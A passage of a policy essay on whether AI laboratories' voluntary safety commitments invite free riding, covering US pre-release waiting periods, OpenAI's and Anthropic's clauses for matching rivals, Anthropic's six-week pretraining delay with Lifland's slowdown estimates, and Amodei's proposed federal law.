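A developer outside the framework can release a model as soon as it is ready, whereas a participant may have to wait 30 days. If a comparable open-weight model normally appears four months after a closed one, which is about the current lag, the wait would shorten the closed model's exclusive period from four months to three. That is a noticeable loss, but the estimate assumes that the open-weight developer gains nothing from seeing the closed model. If the developer trains on the closed model's outputs, the wait delays both models.

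Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models, and described it as a way for developers to cooperate with the government before a release. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill. Officials have considered other tools, including a rule letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Because such a rule would put the duty on the host, it could reach a Chinese developer that has signed no agreement, much as a product standard reaches a foreign exporter.

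The clearest opportunity for companies outside the agreements came in June 2026, when U.S. export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" as a result, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. His forecast came without figures on customers who had switched.

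Chinese models were also gaining users before then. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers had about 17 percent of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, while American developers had about 16 percent. Low prices and the freedom to run a model on one's own computers can explain those gains without any U.S. government restriction. The restriction shows how customers may react when an American company withdraws a model, but it is poor evidence of free riding on a safety promise, because Anthropic withdrew the models to comply with a government order rather than to keep such a promise.

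American companies have much less freedom to stay out than the word "voluntary" suggests. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, quoted by 高, calls the result a soft compliance system, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. So the framework may reach American companies that stay out, through pressure the government can't put on a laboratory in Beijing. Five Democratic senators criticized this approach, saying companies needed clear public rules instead of changing instructions.

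### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies address the free-rider problem in their own safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

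Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic went further in the third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026. It dropped its promise to stop training when its safeguards were not ready, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It still promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This erosion of the policy is unusual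 because the expectation that others would not stop was enough to trigger it, without any particular rival having to act.

Belmark can withdraw a tariff concession in retaliation when Arden takes back one of its own, but a company that never promised anything can trigger OpenAI's clause. The nearest equivalent in trade would be a tariff ceiling that Arden could lift whenever a country outside the GATT raised its duties. OpenAI also decides whether the condition is met, and the people exposed to the extra risk get no compensation. Its clause is stricter than the trade rule in one respect, since OpenAI says it will keep some of the concession in place.

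The reasoning that a small addition to risk is acceptable can fail when several laboratories use it in turn. Suppose three laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all have strong safeguards. One weakly protected model would create a yearly chance of disaster of 6 in 1,000, a second would raise it to 7, and a third to 7.5. If Cedar drops its safeguards first, Birch can say that following Cedar adds only 1 in 1,000, and Alder can then say that doing the same adds only 0.5. Each addition may look small enough to satisfy a clause like OpenAI's, but together they increase the risk by a quarter, from 6 to 7.5 in 1,000. Going back is also harder, because one laboratory restoring its safeguards would lower the risk by only 0.5 in 1,000.

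These clauses may help keep all three companies to their commitments, because Cedar has less to gain from dropping its safeguards first if it expects its rivals to follow. A company might also refuse to promise anything without a way out. But carrying out the threat to drop safeguards would make everyone less safe, and the threat deters only a rival that cares more about keeping its advantage than about saving money on safeguards. I doubt this describes an open-weight developer well behind the frontier, which has few safeguards to drop.

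### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, and kept selling its current products (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company will extend the delay if it is unsatisfied with its progress by January (Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

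Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei would like the law to initially require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days whenever a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives the following median estimates of how much these measures would slow AI down.

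| Measure | Milestone | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with each new model, from January 2027 | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
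| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By this estimate, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5 to 7 percent of its length, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the effect is slightly larger than the model suggests, and calls the figures for the 60-to-90-day wait highly uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods also assume that companies maintain them throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has not promised to do so, and describes its 14-day wait as an experiment.

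This makes the delay a weak test of free riding. A rival that keeps training gains at most a few days on the capabilities that matter most for safety. Its commercial gain could be larger, since Anthropic's next product may come out six weeks late. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, so it could probably afford that.

Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down. No rival appears to have announced a comparable delay by December 5. Five days is very little time for a company to change its training plans, and a company could delay a model without announcing it.

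Rivals have been more willing to support slowing down in principle. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that first called for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Altman has also said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That delay would not slow model development, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, according to the same article.

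Another of Anthropic's measures has spread further. In October Anthropic gave METR staff much the same access as its own employees, so that they could judge its safety practices from inside. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, though each works within an agreed scope. Companies that let in outside assessors give up some secrecy and staff time, but they don't have to delay their next model. If the pattern holds, safety practices will spread from one company to another only when they demand little of the companies that adopt them.

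Amodei is more hopeful, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy them from one another because staff and customers want them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This account is plausible, but Amodei has a clear stake in it. The history of the Seoul commitments offers some independent support, since rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy within months. But Anthropic has since weakened the promise they copied.

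The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the bargain as a whole. Recruits might name a practice mainly to please Anthropic, which could mislead the companies that hear about it. The larger objection is that Anthropic must build leading models to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to build faster too (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead makes the strategy more effective but also speeds up the field.

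As well as relying on example, Amodei proposes a federal law in the November essay. It would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic is prepared to wait 14 days on its own and would accept four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait as well, which suggests how much the behavior of rivals matters.

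Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. The worry has a real basis. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Even if the law exempted companies well below the frontier, the burden would be heaviest for a newcomer trying to reach it. A government that can block a model could also favor companies with friends in office.

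Other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with the charge. The waiting period would restrain whichever company had the most capable new model, which may well be Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz points out. A company seeking only its own advantage would more likely ask for one national rule and protection from liability. I think Anthropic would benefit from binding its rivals, as any company that restrains itself would. That is a good reason to let someone else draft the details, but I don't think it shows much about whether the public would benefit too.

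Even a law of this kind would not apply beyond American jurisdiction. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants safety talks with China alongside strict export controls. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require a deal with Beijing. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed.
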